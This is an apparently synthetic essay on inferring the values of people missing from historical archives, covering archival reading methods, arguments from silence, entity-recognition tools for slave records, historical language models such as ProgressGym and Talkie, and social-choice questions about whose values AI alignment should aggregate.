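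Reversing an official's judgements works only if the official got the facts right. As Stoler (2009) notes in *The Pulse of the Archive*, part of Guha's complaint was that colonial documents reclassified petty crime as political subversion. If a magistrate had recorded a burglary as a rebellion, a historian who reversed only his opinion of it would mistake the burglar for a freedom fighter.

A sympathetic historian can also replace the rebels' values with more familiar ones. The leaders of the Santal rebellion of 1855, in eastern India, said that their god had ordered them to fight. Guha criticises historians on the left who admired the rebellion but treated its religion as a cover for economic protest. According to Lal, Guha was trying to escape both the colonial writers, who saw peasant revolts as a problem of law and order, and the nationalist writers, who saw them as an undeveloped form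 of nationalism or socialism. Someone who wants to know what the Santals valued has to take their religion seriously, even if it doesn't fit the historian's account of the rebellion.

### Learning how officials wrote

Stoler thinks that historians turn too quickly to reading against the grain, because they assume they already know what the grain is. She recommends reading along it first, which means learning how officials gathered information, which phrases they used by habit, whom they believed and what they feared. In an earlier article, *Colonial Archives and the Arts of Governance* (2002), she criticised anthropologists for mining archives for content while paying little attention to the documents' placement and form.

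Her own material is the archive of the Dutch colonial government in what is now Indonesia. In 1876 someone murdered a planter's wife and children in Sumatra, and officials collected many reports about it. Some were detailed even though their writers knew little about the attack, and rumour was hard to separate from fact. A historian who assumes the government was well informed and reverses the claims in one of its confident reports may only be reversing a guess.

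Reading along the grain also shows which words are informative. If the steward called every gathering of labourers seditious, including weddings, we learn almost nothing from his remark about the chapel, but if he used the word only twice in thirty years, something unusual probably happened there. The pious phrases in the Ottoman deeds can be judged the same way, by how often they appear.

On its own, this approach tells us mainly about officials. Stoler says that several of her chapters stay largely within the state's view. *Un making the Archive* presents the two approaches as complementary, and warns that a reader who looks only for what is missing can oversimplify what is there. It makes sense to use them in Stoler's order, because a reader has to know the routine to recognise a departure from it.

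A document can be useful even when the speaker is lying. Natalie Zemon Davis studied the stories people in sixteenth-century France told when asking the king to pardon crimes such as killing someone. According to Stoler, Davis asked what people thought a good story was and how they accounted for motive. If many killers claimed to have been defending their honour, some were probably lying, but they evidently expected the king to find that motive forgivable. A historian can therefore learn about a shared norm from these letters without knowing whether any particular writer believed in it.

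### Whose voice is it?

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak raised a more basic objection in *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988). Guha and his colleagues wanted to recover the point of view of the "subaltern", a term for people shut out of power. Spivak argued that when scholars claim to have done this, the voice they present may be their own.

One of Spivak's examples is the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. British officials who banned it presented themselves as rescuing the women. Indian defenders of the custom said the women had wanted to die. Each side attributed a wish to the widows, and Spivak did not find their own testimony in either account. A historian who reverses the British version ends up with the defenders' version, which is no better as evidence of what the women wanted.

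Spivak also discusses Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri waited until she was menstruating, apparently so that nobody could blame her death on an illicit pregnancy. About a decade later it emerged that she had belonged to a group fighting for independence and had been unable to carry out an assassination. When Spivak asked about her many years afterwards, people still attributed her death to a love affair, despite Bhaduri's efforts to control what it would mean.

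*Becoming Ethnographic*, an essay on inquisition records, questions the authority that historians such as Ginzburg draw from having worked in these archives, as if the archive were a reliable local informant.

Spivak's objection does not defeat every attempt at recovery. Menocchio said some things so often, and at such risk, that the historian needs to add little interpretation. The objection is much stronger when someone infers the feelings of a whole class from a few sentences in a hostile record. One safeguard is to decide beforehand what evidence would count against the preferred reading. If a historian treats labourers' complaints as resentment, their deference as fear and their silence as caution, the method rules out finding that they approved of deferring, whatever the documents contain.

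### What silence is worth

If nobody has found a complaint by the district's labourers about having to defer, concluding that they didn't mind is an argument from silence. In 1898 the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos accepted such arguments only under strict conditions, chiefly that a source's writer meant to record every fact of that kind and would have known about this one. In *The Argument from Silence* (2014), the philosopher Timothy McGrew showed how Bayes' theorem replaces this all-or-nothing test with degrees of support.

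Let R be the claim that labourers resented the norm. Let a be the chance that we would have a trace of resentment if they did, and b the chance that we would have one anyway, for example because a nervous steward imagined it. Then

P(R | silence) = P(R) × (1 − a) / [P(R) × (1 − a) + (1 − P(R)) × (1 − b)]

Suppose the historian starts with even odds, so P(R) is 0.5, and b is 0.01. If a is 0.1, the belief after finding nothing is

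0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.476

or about 48%. The silence has hardly changed anything.

| Chance that resentment would leave a trace | Belief in resentment after silence | Belief in resentment after finding a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 99% |

A trace is strong evidence in every row, but silence is strong evidence only in the last row. The figures for a trace depend on b being small. If the steward was prone to imagining plots, so that b was 0.05, a trace in the first row would raise the belief to only 67%.

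For the historian, estimating a is harder than the arithmetic. One way is to break it into stages, as with the losses between speech and training data. Suppose that resentful labourers had a 40% chance of complaining where the steward could hear, that he had a 50% chance of writing down a complaint he heard, and that the estate book had a 50% chance of surviving. Then a is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1.

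Closer supervision can make silence less informative. Suppose the landlord began fining people for insolence and had the steward record every case. The chance that a complaint he hears is recorded rises to 100%. But if the fines reduce the chance that anyone complains within earshot to 10%, a falls to 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An empty list of offences would then be even weaker evidence of contentment than the old estate book, even if the steward recorded everything he heard. This is the hidden transcript problem again, since people save their complaints for when the steward has gone.

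Silence is more informative when people had an occasion to mention the missing item. In 1789, French villages drew up lists of grievances for the king. If a village complained about several taxes and about the lord's pigeons but not about having to show him respect, the omission is informative. It would be less so if the lord's own judge had chaired the meeting, as often happened.

As with agreement between proxies, silence from several sources is stronger evidence than silence from one only if the sources are independent. If ten independent archives each had a 10% chance of containing a trace, finding nothing in any of them would lower the belief from 50% to about 28%. But if all ten held the papers of landlords who thought labourers' opinions weren't worth recording, finding nothing in all of them would be little more informative than finding nothing in one.

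Historians can easily overestimate a, because what seems important to them may not have seemed worth mentioning at the time. Pliny the Younger saw Vesuvius erupt in AD 79 and wrote two long letters about it, but did not mention that it destroyed Pompeii. Trouillot describes a more serious version of this problem when he argues that people at the time found the Haitian Revolution unthinkable. If a writer could not imagine that enslaved people had political aims, his failure to mention any is no evidence that they had none.

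### Fragments and invented scenes

Some historians have tried to do more with silences than estimate how much they matter. In *Dispossessed Lives* (2016), Marisa Fuentes studied enslaved women in eighteenth-century Bridgetown, Barbados, who appear in the archives mostly as property or as victims of punishment. She calls her method reading along the bias grain. Cloth stretches when pulled diagonally to the weave, and Fuentes similarly tries to stretch an archival fragment by surrounding it with everything else she can find out about the place.

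One of Fuentes's fragments is a newspaper advertisement for a runaway named Jane, which lists scars from her African homeland, a brand on her breast and a knife wound in her neck. None of Jane's own words survive. Fuentes reconstructs the town that a fugitive would have had to cross, including the jail where the authorities held captured runaways. She also considers how the marks on Jane's body would have made her easier to identify.

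This careful work helps to establish Jane's options and what she risked by running away. But Fuentes doesn't claim to know what Jane hoped to find. She is also wary of calling everything that enslaved women did resistance, because that can make them seem freer than they were.

Saidiya Hartman went further in *Venus in Two Acts* (2008), an essay about two girls who died on a slave ship. The ship's captain stood trial for murder in 1792, and the jury acquitted him. One of the girls, called Venus, appears only briefly in the trial records. Hartman says she wanted to write a scene in which the girls became friends and one comforted the other as she died. She decided not to, because nothing in the archive supported it and because it might have consoled readers more than it honoured the girls.

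The essay introduced critical fabulation, in which a writer rearranges the known elements of a story and imagines what people might have said or done, while making clear that nobody can know. Hartman used a freer version in *Wayward Lives, Beautiful Experiments* (2019), which follows young Black women in New York and Philadelphia in the early twentieth century. Her sources included reports by social workers and prison officials, who mostly described these women as problems, but Hartman wrote about them as people experimenting with new ways to live.

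The argument for critical fabulation is that ordinary historical caution is not neutral. A historian who repeats only what the documents support will describe Venus in the terms of the people who enslaved her, and readers may forget there was more to know. An openly imagined scene shows them where the documentary evidence ends.

The objection is that Hartman's scene of friendship between the two girls supplies values no source attests. The trial records would be the same if the girls had disliked each other or never spoken, so they cannot raise the probability that the two were friends. The scene shows what Hartman finds plausible and humane.

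Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, and they concern different uses.

A reader of Hartman's essay knows that the friendship is imagined. But if someone added such scenes to a corpus without labelling them, a program that scored the corpus for values would count them as testimony. Language models that speak for missing people raise the same problem.

### What software can find

Computers can take over some steps in critical reading, most easily the first, which is finding the people. This matters for records such as the wills of Dutch East India Company employees, about 10,000 of which survive in the Dutch National Archives, mostly from the eighteenth century. Nineteenth-century archivists made an index of names but listed only the European men who had made the wills, even when a husband and wife had made one together. Enslaved people appear in the wills as heirs, creditors,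 debtors, concubines and property, but nobody could look them up.

In one will, a Company bookkeeper named Thiberius Domingo freed two enslaved people, Poedak and Bermoela, on condition that they first joined the Reformed Church. He left his estate to his eleven-month-old adopted son. If the boy died before he grew up or married, a third of the estate would go to his mother, Poedak. A historian using the old index could find Domingo but not Poedak.

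Luthra and colleagues wanted software that could find people like Poedak. Standard programs for named entity recognition look for the names of people, places and organisations. They would miss anyone whom a notary described only as "the male slave", so the team also marked unnamed people. They recorded each person's gender, legal status and role in the will, but only where the text made these clear. Their annotators covered 2,193 pages, about 4% of the collection, and made 68,429 annotations. The team trained several models on most of these pages and tested them on the rest.

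The next table gives the results for the model trained on several of these tasks together. A prediction counts as correct here if it has the right label and overlaps with the human annotation by at least one word.

| What the model looked for | Share of its findings that were correct | Share of the human annotations it found |
|---|---|---|
| People, places and organisations | 69% | 59% |
| Gender | 72% | 64% |
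| Legal status | 70% | 66% |

When Luthra and colleagues counted only exact matches with the words human annotators had marked, the model found only 42% of the people, places and organisations. The annotators also often disagreed about exactly where a mention began and ended, so the looser test is probably fairer. The published scores for legal status do not show separately how well the model found enslaved people, which a historian would most want to know.

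These models date from 2022, and current ones would probably do much better. They also worked from computer transcriptions of old handwriting, with errors in roughly 5% to 7% of characters. In *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), Mark Humphries and colleagues used general-purpose language models to correct transcriptions of handwritten English documents, cutting the error rate to as low as 1.8%.

Failing to find a mention is stronger evidence that none exists when the search is better at finding them. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular will mentions an enslaved person. Finding nobody in the old index leaves that chance at 50%, because the archivists left enslaved people out. If a program finds 60% of such mentions and makes no false alarms, finding nobody lowers the chance to 29%.

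Other software helps with the next step, collecting what each fragment contains. In *Multilingual Event Extraction from Historical Newspaper Adverts* (2023), Nadav Borenstein and colleagues worked with advertisements in English, French and Dutch for people who had escaped slavery. They had a model answer a fixed set of questions about each advertisement by picking out the relevant words. This worked surprisingly well even with few labelled examples, but the method was difficult to transfer between historical languages. A historian could use the results to compare thousands of advertisements like Jane's, but would still have to decide which details the enslaver had reason to misstate.

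In *The Image of Absence* (2013), Lauren Klein studied James Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved and had trained as a chef in Paris. Hemings left almost no writing, but Jefferson and his correspondents mentioned him in their letters. Klein used language-processing tools to find connections among the people in those letters and drew them as a diagram. The diagram shows how many people discussed and directed Hemings's life, but it doesn't include his own account. Her method automates tracing who wrote about a person missing from the record, and she deliberately doesn't use it to guess what Hemings thought.

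After these programs run, a historian still has to judge why an official wrote something, how likely a complaint was to leave a record, and what a person's conduct meant. Luthra and colleagues add that even the labels need care, because sorting people by legal status can repeat the categories used by those who enslaved them. For a similar reason, they chose not to have the software detect people's origins.

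Poedak's case shows how much interpretation remains after a search succeeds. A program can find her name, her legal status and her place in the will. If a church register showed that she later joined the Reformed Church, that would be weak evidence of her faith, because Domingo had made joining a condition of her freedom.

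## What language models trained on old text can say about the missing

Some researchers hope that historical language models, which are trained or tuned on text from before a chosen date, could answer for people like Poedak, who can no longer be asked what they believed. If someone built such a model from the surviving writing of the district of 1,000 adults and prompted it to answer as a labourer, it would probably produce a fluent opinion about deferring to landlords, even though labourers wrote none of the text it was built from.

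### Building a model and asking it about values

Builders usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict each next token (a word or piece of one) across a large corpus. The model can then continue a passage but is poor at answering questions. In instruction tuning, they train it further on examples of requests and good responses. Modern values can enter during pretraining through later text that slips into the corpus, and during instruction tuning through example answers from modern people and models.

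Researchers then ask about values in two main ways. They can offer fixed answers to a question and calculate the probability the model assigns to each, or they can let the model write freely and have a person or another model judge the result. Probabilities are more useful for inferring values because in principle they could match the share of a population that held each view.

### ProgressGym's models for nine centuries

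Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry that AI systems that learn today's values will help entrench today's moral mistakes. To test methods for following or predicting moral change, they built separate models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, as stand-ins for the people of that century.

The corpus has 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022, nearly all in English. The last column of the table shows the number of documents multiplied by their average length.

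| Source | Documents | Average characters | Share of all characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 314,328 | 10.8% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 309,769 | 2.5% |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 115,688 | 18.0% |
| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 15,146 | 68.6% |

More than two-thirds of the text comes from a collection of legal and official documents, which also includes letters by the founders of the United States.

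The team built and questioned the models in four steps:

1. Clean the text. Simple rules removed about 15% of the characters in an average document. A small modern language model, Mistral-7B, then tidied the rest and translated old English and foreign languages into modern English.
2. Continue the pretraining of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, on each century's text. The team did this with an 8-billion-parameter version and a 70-billion-parameter version, which made 18 models. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)
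3. Tune each model on about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had judged to be timeless and neutral about values.
4. Give each model 5,104 multiple-choice questions and combine its answers into scores on 19 dimensions, such as avoiding deception and loyalty to one's group. The closeness of two models' values is then the cosine similarity of their lists of 19 scores.

Llama 3 had learned from the modern web before it saw any of this material. The cleaning step also replaced the original wording, which is a more drastic change than a web quality filter makes. When asked about God and the king, the larger thirteenth-century model replied that "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A modern encyclopaedia describes monarchy this way, but a subject of Henry III would hardly have done so. The questionnaire has a similar problem. The team used GPT-4 to remove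 questions tied to a particular period, but one of the published examples concerns a university student who has missed a graded assignment.

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless use the century models as the "ground truth" for human values in their tests. In one test, an AI system learns from each century's model in turn and earns points for matching its 19 scores. A system that matches every score perfectly would get 8 points out of 8 even if the century models were wrong about every century.

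Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus lacks cultural diversity, that its mix of sources changes over time, and that their evaluations suggest the models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. They also point out that getting an unbiased estimate from biased text requires a model of how the bias arose, as reweighting does too.

The changing mix of texts could skew the team's findings. Their measure of religion peaks in the sixteenth century and drops sharply after the seventeenth, which they link to the Reformation and the Enlightenment. That is plausible, but the measure would also drop if the later text contained a smaller share of sermons and a larger share of statutes. On some moral questions, models trained on different centuries hardly differ. The team suggests that basic morality has been stable, but the models might agree only because they all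 started as Llama 3.

ProgressGym may still be useful for comparing methods that track values as they change, but its thirteenth-century models are weak evidence of what anyone valued then, including the people who wrote.

### Models trained only on old text

Training a model from scratch on old text avoids the problem with Llama 3. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that even careful prompting cannot remove a modern model's knowledge of later events. Their group in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models pretrained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. They hope that such models will extend measures of attitudes and beliefs to periods before surveys. The project invites users to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913, which leaves out people without an education. Göttlich and colleagues also report a warning from another researcher,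 Ahmad, that these models condense archives shaped by unequal survival, digitisation and access to AI, and by the dominance of some languages.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Institutional Books, a collection digitised from Harvard's libraries, supplied 97.68% of that text. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, supplied 0.07%. They record the speech of many people who never wrote a book, although the court had power over most of them. To raise the proceedings' share to 10%, the builders would have to count each page about 154 times, and the model would then depend heavily on what a few reporters wrote down in one courtroom.

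Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of the tuning stage by limiting each example answer to words from its historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They made one version of the model with about 1,000 such examples and another with 287,860. The restriction should reduce anachronism, but it doesn't help represent people missing from the library, because the example answers come from the same kinds of text.

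Talkie was the largest of these models when it came out in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say in *Introducing talkie* that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Some later text got through their filter, so the model contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

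The cutoff is also only the latest date in the corpus, as Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* notes. An answer from Talkie can mix an opinion from the 1850s with one from the 1920s, even if nobody ever held both. Breen, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, describes the experience as talking to a "simulated collectivity" rather than a single person.

### The dispute over Talkie

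Talkie's makers are mainly interested in AI. They want to measure how surprising events after a model's cutoff are to it, whether it could arrive at later inventions, and how much of what researchers believe about language models only reflects training on web text. They also tested whether a model trained on text without computer programs could learn to write one from examples, and it wrote some correct one-line programs. None of these questions requires a fair sample of the people alive in 1930.

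Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made chat data because it would have given the model modern knowledge, style and expectations of how an assistant should behave. Their first tuning examples came from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar books. But they still needed modern help to make the model follow instructions. One version of Claude rated the model's answers during training, and another took part in practice conversations. They acknowledge that this inevitably made the model's behaviour less true to the period. After this training, an earlier version of the model answered in lists, like a web article. They hope that historical models will eventually be good enough to do the rating.

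In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, the historians Polay, Farr and Jack argue that the model's corpus is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, so the chatbot speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". The corpus excludes handwriting and most other languages, and the makers have not released a list of its sources. Farr, who studies the transcription of archives, met two of the makers five months before the chatbot's release. She says she asked what the corpus would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps, and that they showed only vague interest.

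The critics also object to how the chatbot presents its answers. When a user asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, Talkie produced a refusal and a statement that the races should be kept apart. The makers later added a warning that hides such answers until the user clicks to see them. According to Polay and colleagues, the makers had described stronger safeguards as putting "their thumb on the scale". The critics reply that the choice of texts had already biased the answers.

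The charge about the corpus seems right, and the makers' description largely supports it. They used printed text, mostly in English, though they plan to add other languages. Black parents were also people of 1930, and many would have answered the question about the professor differently. Safeguards against bigoted answers would make the model a worse guide to what white authors published without adding those parents' views to the corpus. It would help more to label each answer as incomplete and at best a narrow perspective, as the critics suggest.

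How the makers present the model matters because people learn from it. They open their post by asking readers whether they have ever daydreamed about talking to someone from the past. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people talked to either Talkie or a current model and tried to predict its moral judgements. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. Surveys suggest that this change brought their views closer to the truth, but it also shows that a short conversation with the model can change how someone sees a whole society.

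### Telling a model to answer as someone else

A defender of these models could reply that users should simply ask for another point of view. If Talkie sounds like a prosperous author by default, users can tell it to answer as a farmhand.

Whether a language model can estimate the views of people missing from a corpus depends on who is in it. Suppose a corpus has letters from landowners in the town and the country, but from tradespeople only in the town. Asking the model for a country tradesperson's view is interpolation, which means estimating a view that lies among recorded ones. The answer could be reasonable, because the corpus covers both tradespeople and the country. Asking for a labourer's view is extrapolation, which means going beyond the recorded views, because the corpus has no letters from labourers. The model will write equally fluent prose in both cases, so a reader can't tell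 from the answer which one it is.

The model does have some material about labourers, because other people described them. Suppose that each of the district's 50 surviving authors mentions one labourer's attitude to the landlord. The 40 landowners describe 36 approving labourers and 4 resentful ones, and the 10 tradespeople describe 5 of each. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would make 82% of simulated labourers approve (41 out of 50), when the true figure is 20%. At that rate, 574 of the district's 700 labourers would approve. Adding the 165 landowners and tradespeople who approve brings the estimate for the district to 73.9%, almost the same as the 74% from counting the surviving authors.

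I chose these numbers, and others would give different results. But the simulated labourers would give the same answers whether 5% or 95% of real labourers had approved, as long as the authors described them in the same way. So the simulation does not narrow the district's bounds of 16.5% to 86.5%. It resembles critical fabulation, but its answers do not show where the evidence stops.

Information theory has a general result about this, called the data processing inequality. Let L be the labourers' real views, C the corpus and A the model's answers. If the model learns about labourers only through the corpus, then

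I(L; A) ≤ I(L; C)

where I is the amount that knowing one thing tells us about another. A model can make information in the corpus easier to find, and may notice patterns that a human reader would miss, but it cannot add any.

A larger corpus can add some information about the missing. If labourers in a neighbouring county wrote letters, a model could learn from those letters and apply what it learned to the missing labourers in the district. The researcher would be assuming that labourers in the two counties held similar views, and that those who wrote letters resembled those who did not. These are the usual assumptions of reweighting, but they are harder to see inside a model than in a table of weights.

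### How well models take on a recorded point of view

Interpolation is easier to test because the answers can be compared with real texts. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave models passages from books of 1905 to 1914 to continue. A separate program then estimated when each continuation was written, and the team measured how far these dates diverged from the program's estimates for real passages, using the same 0-to-1 scale as the newspaper comparison.

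| Method | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, given 20 examples | 0.350 |
| Small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

Showing GPT-4o more examples did not help, but after the team tuned a smaller version, the program could barely distinguish its style from that of real passages. Human experts were harder to fool. In a further test, when given a real passage and three model answers to the same question, they picked the real one 56% of the time and a tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Even experts found it hard to judge a passage on its own, and one difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound.

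Newer models do much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Many ask for an answer from a specific perspective. One asks how the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu, writing in 1922, would have judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead before Macaulay. The test uses a British government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay, as a wrong answer.

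The table shows scores for the questions that require a model to write a passage or a line of dialogue. The team set the scale so that real answers from the period average 90.

| Model | Score for writing in context |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 |
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong contexts | 54.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 |

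GPT-5.4's score fell by almost 14 points when the team swapped the descriptions of the supposed speakers, so the model uses the description rather than just writing generic old prose. Talkie did poorly here, probably in part because it is worse at following complicated instructions. When the researchers instead measured the probability of authentic answers, Talkie beat the other open models they tested, but it still gave the highest probability to the authentic answer in only about a quarter of the writing questions.

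The remaining errors are a particular problem for value inference. Underwood and colleagues found that the best models exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present-day norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women can become excessively pious. Scoring simulated Victorian women for religious feeling would therefore partly measure this exaggeration.

The test also covers only published authors. The team sought out under-represented ones, including women, a formerly enslaved man, and writers published in Bombay and Tokyo. But they say that published writing mostly reflects elite experience, and that a model claiming to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build. A score of 71.7 is good evidence that a model can imitate many kinds of published author, but little evidence of how well it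 would represent a labourer.

### One answer for a whole group

Half of the district's tradespeople approved of deferring to the landlord and half did not, so a researcher estimating their views would want simulated tradespeople to split evenly too, and could not rely on one simulated tradesperson's answer, however convincing.

Social scientists have tried using language models to simulate survey respondents, and the early results were discouraging. According to Underwood and colleagues, James Bisbee and colleagues found that the simulated answers were more biased than real survey data and left out minority opinions in particular. Julien Boelaert and colleagues argued that the way developers train these models makes them misrepresent how diverse people are. Both papers predate the current reasoning models, which may have different faults. But historical models could also misrepresent how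 diverse people were, and historians rarely have a survey that would reveal it.

Part of the flattening can come from a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. For a one-word choice between yes and no, where yes has probability p, the chance of getting yes at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a sampling temperature of 1, a model outputs "yes" with the probability it assigns to that answer. ProgressGym's default temperature for generating text is 0.2, at which a model that assigned "yes" a probability of 60% would output it 88% of the time. If a model had somehow learned that exactly 20% of labourers approved of deference, only about one simulated labourer in 1,000 would express approval at this setting.

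Researchers can avoid this by setting the temperature to 1 or reading the probabilities directly, but neither helps if the probabilities are wrong. A model can also get a group's average right while predicting the same views for everyone in it. For example, it might give both chapel-goers and drinkers among the labourers a 20% chance of approving, when nearly all the approval came from one of those subgroups.

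### Tests that a model could fail

ProgressGym's ground truth has the problem that Devereaux (2026), in *Success Without Measure*, calls endogenous validation. The procedure that turns texts into scores also determines the evidence that researchers use to judge those scores, so a method can pass its own tests without showing that the scores measure anyone's psychology. Devereaux argues that a strong claim to measure past minds needs credible conditions under which it could prove wrong. The comparison of Song officials' prose with their known political positions met this standard better than most, because the scores could have failed to match those positions.

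A related problem arises when researchers use a model to label old texts or simulated answers, because a model can have high accuracy and still miss many of the cases they are looking for. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* compared GPT-5.5's labels with human labels on 200 paragraphs. The model's accuracy averaged 94% across six emotions, but its F1 score, which here weights paragraphs with and without the emotion equally, averaged only 0.69. Its F1 score for irony was 0.60. Suppose 10 of the 200 paragraphs are angry, and a model finds 5 of them and wrongly marks 5 others. It has labeled 190 paragraphs (95%) correctly but missed half of the angry ones.

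If experts label a random sample of the texts, researchers can correct this kind of error:

corrected average = average of the model's labels − the model's average error on the expert sample

Suppose a model labels 82% of the 5,000 surviving authors in the larger version of the district as approving of deference. Experts read 200 of the authors, chosen at random, and find that the model's figure is 8 points too high. The corrected figure of 74% is right for the surviving authors but not for the district, because there are no texts by labourers for experts to sample and label.

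The most direct way to test whether a model can speak for a missing group is to create a missing group on purpose:

1. Choose a group that left plenty of text, such as tradespeople, and have experts measure its members' values from what they wrote.
2. Remove everything the group wrote from the corpus, including quotations and reprints, but keep what other people wrote about them.
3. Train a model on the rest and ask it to answer as members of the group.
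4. Compare its answers with the experts' measurements, and with a simple guess that the group thought like the nearest group still in the corpus.
5. Repeat this for many groups and many values, since a model could be right once by luck.

The result can be a single number:

share recovered = 1 − (model's error / simple guess's error)

Suppose the researchers withhold text by the district's tradespeople from training. The simple guess is that 80% of them approved, like the landowners, which is 30 points too high. If the model predicts 70%, its error is 20 points, so it has recovered a third of the difference. A negative fraction would mean that the model did worse than the simple guess. The researchers should also train a second model with the tradespeople's text included. If that model also does badly, the cause is the model's limited abilities rather than the missing text.

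Commercial models are unsuitable for this because they have probably already seen some of the hidden text, but small historical models are affordable. Underwood and colleagues put the cost of training their 774-million-parameter model at about $1,440. They also suggest tuning models with and without the work of a particular group of novelists to see how those writers changed opinions about marriage. That experiment would use the same kind of model to study influence rather than to recover missing views.

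Good results on the main published evaluations of these models don't show that a model can recover the values of people missing from its training data. ProgressGym's tests compare AI systems with its own century models. Talkie's makers and Luo and colleagues checked general ability and how surprising later events were. Chronologic compares answers with published texts, but doesn't remove any group from the training data.

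Success on the hidden-group test would not show that the model's predictions about labourers are correct. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* explains that researchers can check predictions for missing data against a source with known answers only if they are willing to treat that source as informative about the missing cases. The tradespeople whose text researchers hid for the test could write, had paper, and mattered enough for somebody to keep their letters. The labourers may have differed from them in all these ways.

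Spoken testimony would make a better hidden group. The Federal Writers' Project interviewed formerly enslaved people after Talkie's cutoff, so researchers could ask Talkie to answer as people of the same ages from the same states, once they had checked that its corpus contained none of the interviews. The group would be only partly hidden, because some former slaves published autobiographies before 1931. The benchmark would also be imperfect, because answers about former masters varied with the interviewer's race. But even the lower of Escott's two figures for unfavourable views was 26%, so a model that gave 5% would clearly have failed.

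## Whose values the correction should aim at

Suppose an honest letter survived from every one of the district's 1,000 adults, including labourers who had dictated theirs to a friend. A researcher would not need weights, bounds or a language model to correct for missing people, but would still have to decide how to count the letters to get a single figure for approval of deferring to the landlord.

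| How the researcher counts | Calculation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Each person equally | 305 / 1,000 | 30.5% |
| Each of the three classes equally | (80 + 50 + 20) / 3 | 50% |
| Labourers and everyone else equally | (20 + 55) / 2 | 37.5% |
| Each labourer twice | (165 + 280) / (300 + 1,400) | 26.2% |
| Only the people left after the landlord drives out the league's 420 members | 305 / 580 | 52.6% |

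All five figures are correct, and collecting more letters could not determine which one to use. Every correction implicitly involves the same choice. Reweighting, for example, requires each group's share of the target population, so someone has to choose that population first.

Baum (2020) argues that society has no single combined ethical view for an AI system to follow, because the system's designers first have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

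### The main targets

The case for counting each person equally is that nobody's opinion should matter more because of who they are. This principle is known as anonymity in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists it among the field's most basic requirements. Counting the three classes equally violates it, because it gives one landowner as much influence as 14 labourers.

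*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a related standard for AI systems. It groups people by their favourite answer and requires, for every group,

chance that the system gives the group's favourite answer / group's share of the population ≥ α

where a higher α means closer to proportional. In the district, 30.5% favour deference and 69.5% do not. A system that always sided with the majority would score 0. One that favoured deference 20% of the time would score 0.20 / 0.305, or 0.66, and one that favoured it 30.5% of the time would score 1. The measure ignores second choices, so it would not register a compromise that both sides could live with.

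Counting everyone who ever lived also requires deciding how to weight people from different periods. If the district had 4,000 adults a century later and 10% of them approved, weighting every person equally would give 14.1% approval across both periods, while weighting the periods equally would give about 20%. *Aggregative principles of social justice* discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher William MacAskill in which a planner expects to live every life in turn, past, present and future. Such a planner would not ignore people because of when they lived. But this argument is about whose welfare matters, so it supports counting past opinions only if opinions are a good guide to welfare.

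A more practical reason to count people who have gone is that someone could change a society's combined values by changing who belongs to it, even through genocide, as Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. The last row of the table shows this on a small scale, with the landlord getting a majority for deference without changing anyone's mind.

Giving groups equal standing protects small minorities. In a count of individuals, a group that makes up 1% of the population can move the average by at most one percentage point, however distinctive its way of life. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), several studies have found that a standard way of training language models on human ratings can give minority groups too little weight. But equal standing makes the answer depend on who draws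 the groups. Merging landowners with tradespeople lowers the figure from 50% to 37.5%. Instead dividing the labourers into farmhands and mill workers with the same opinions lowers it from 50% to 42.5%.

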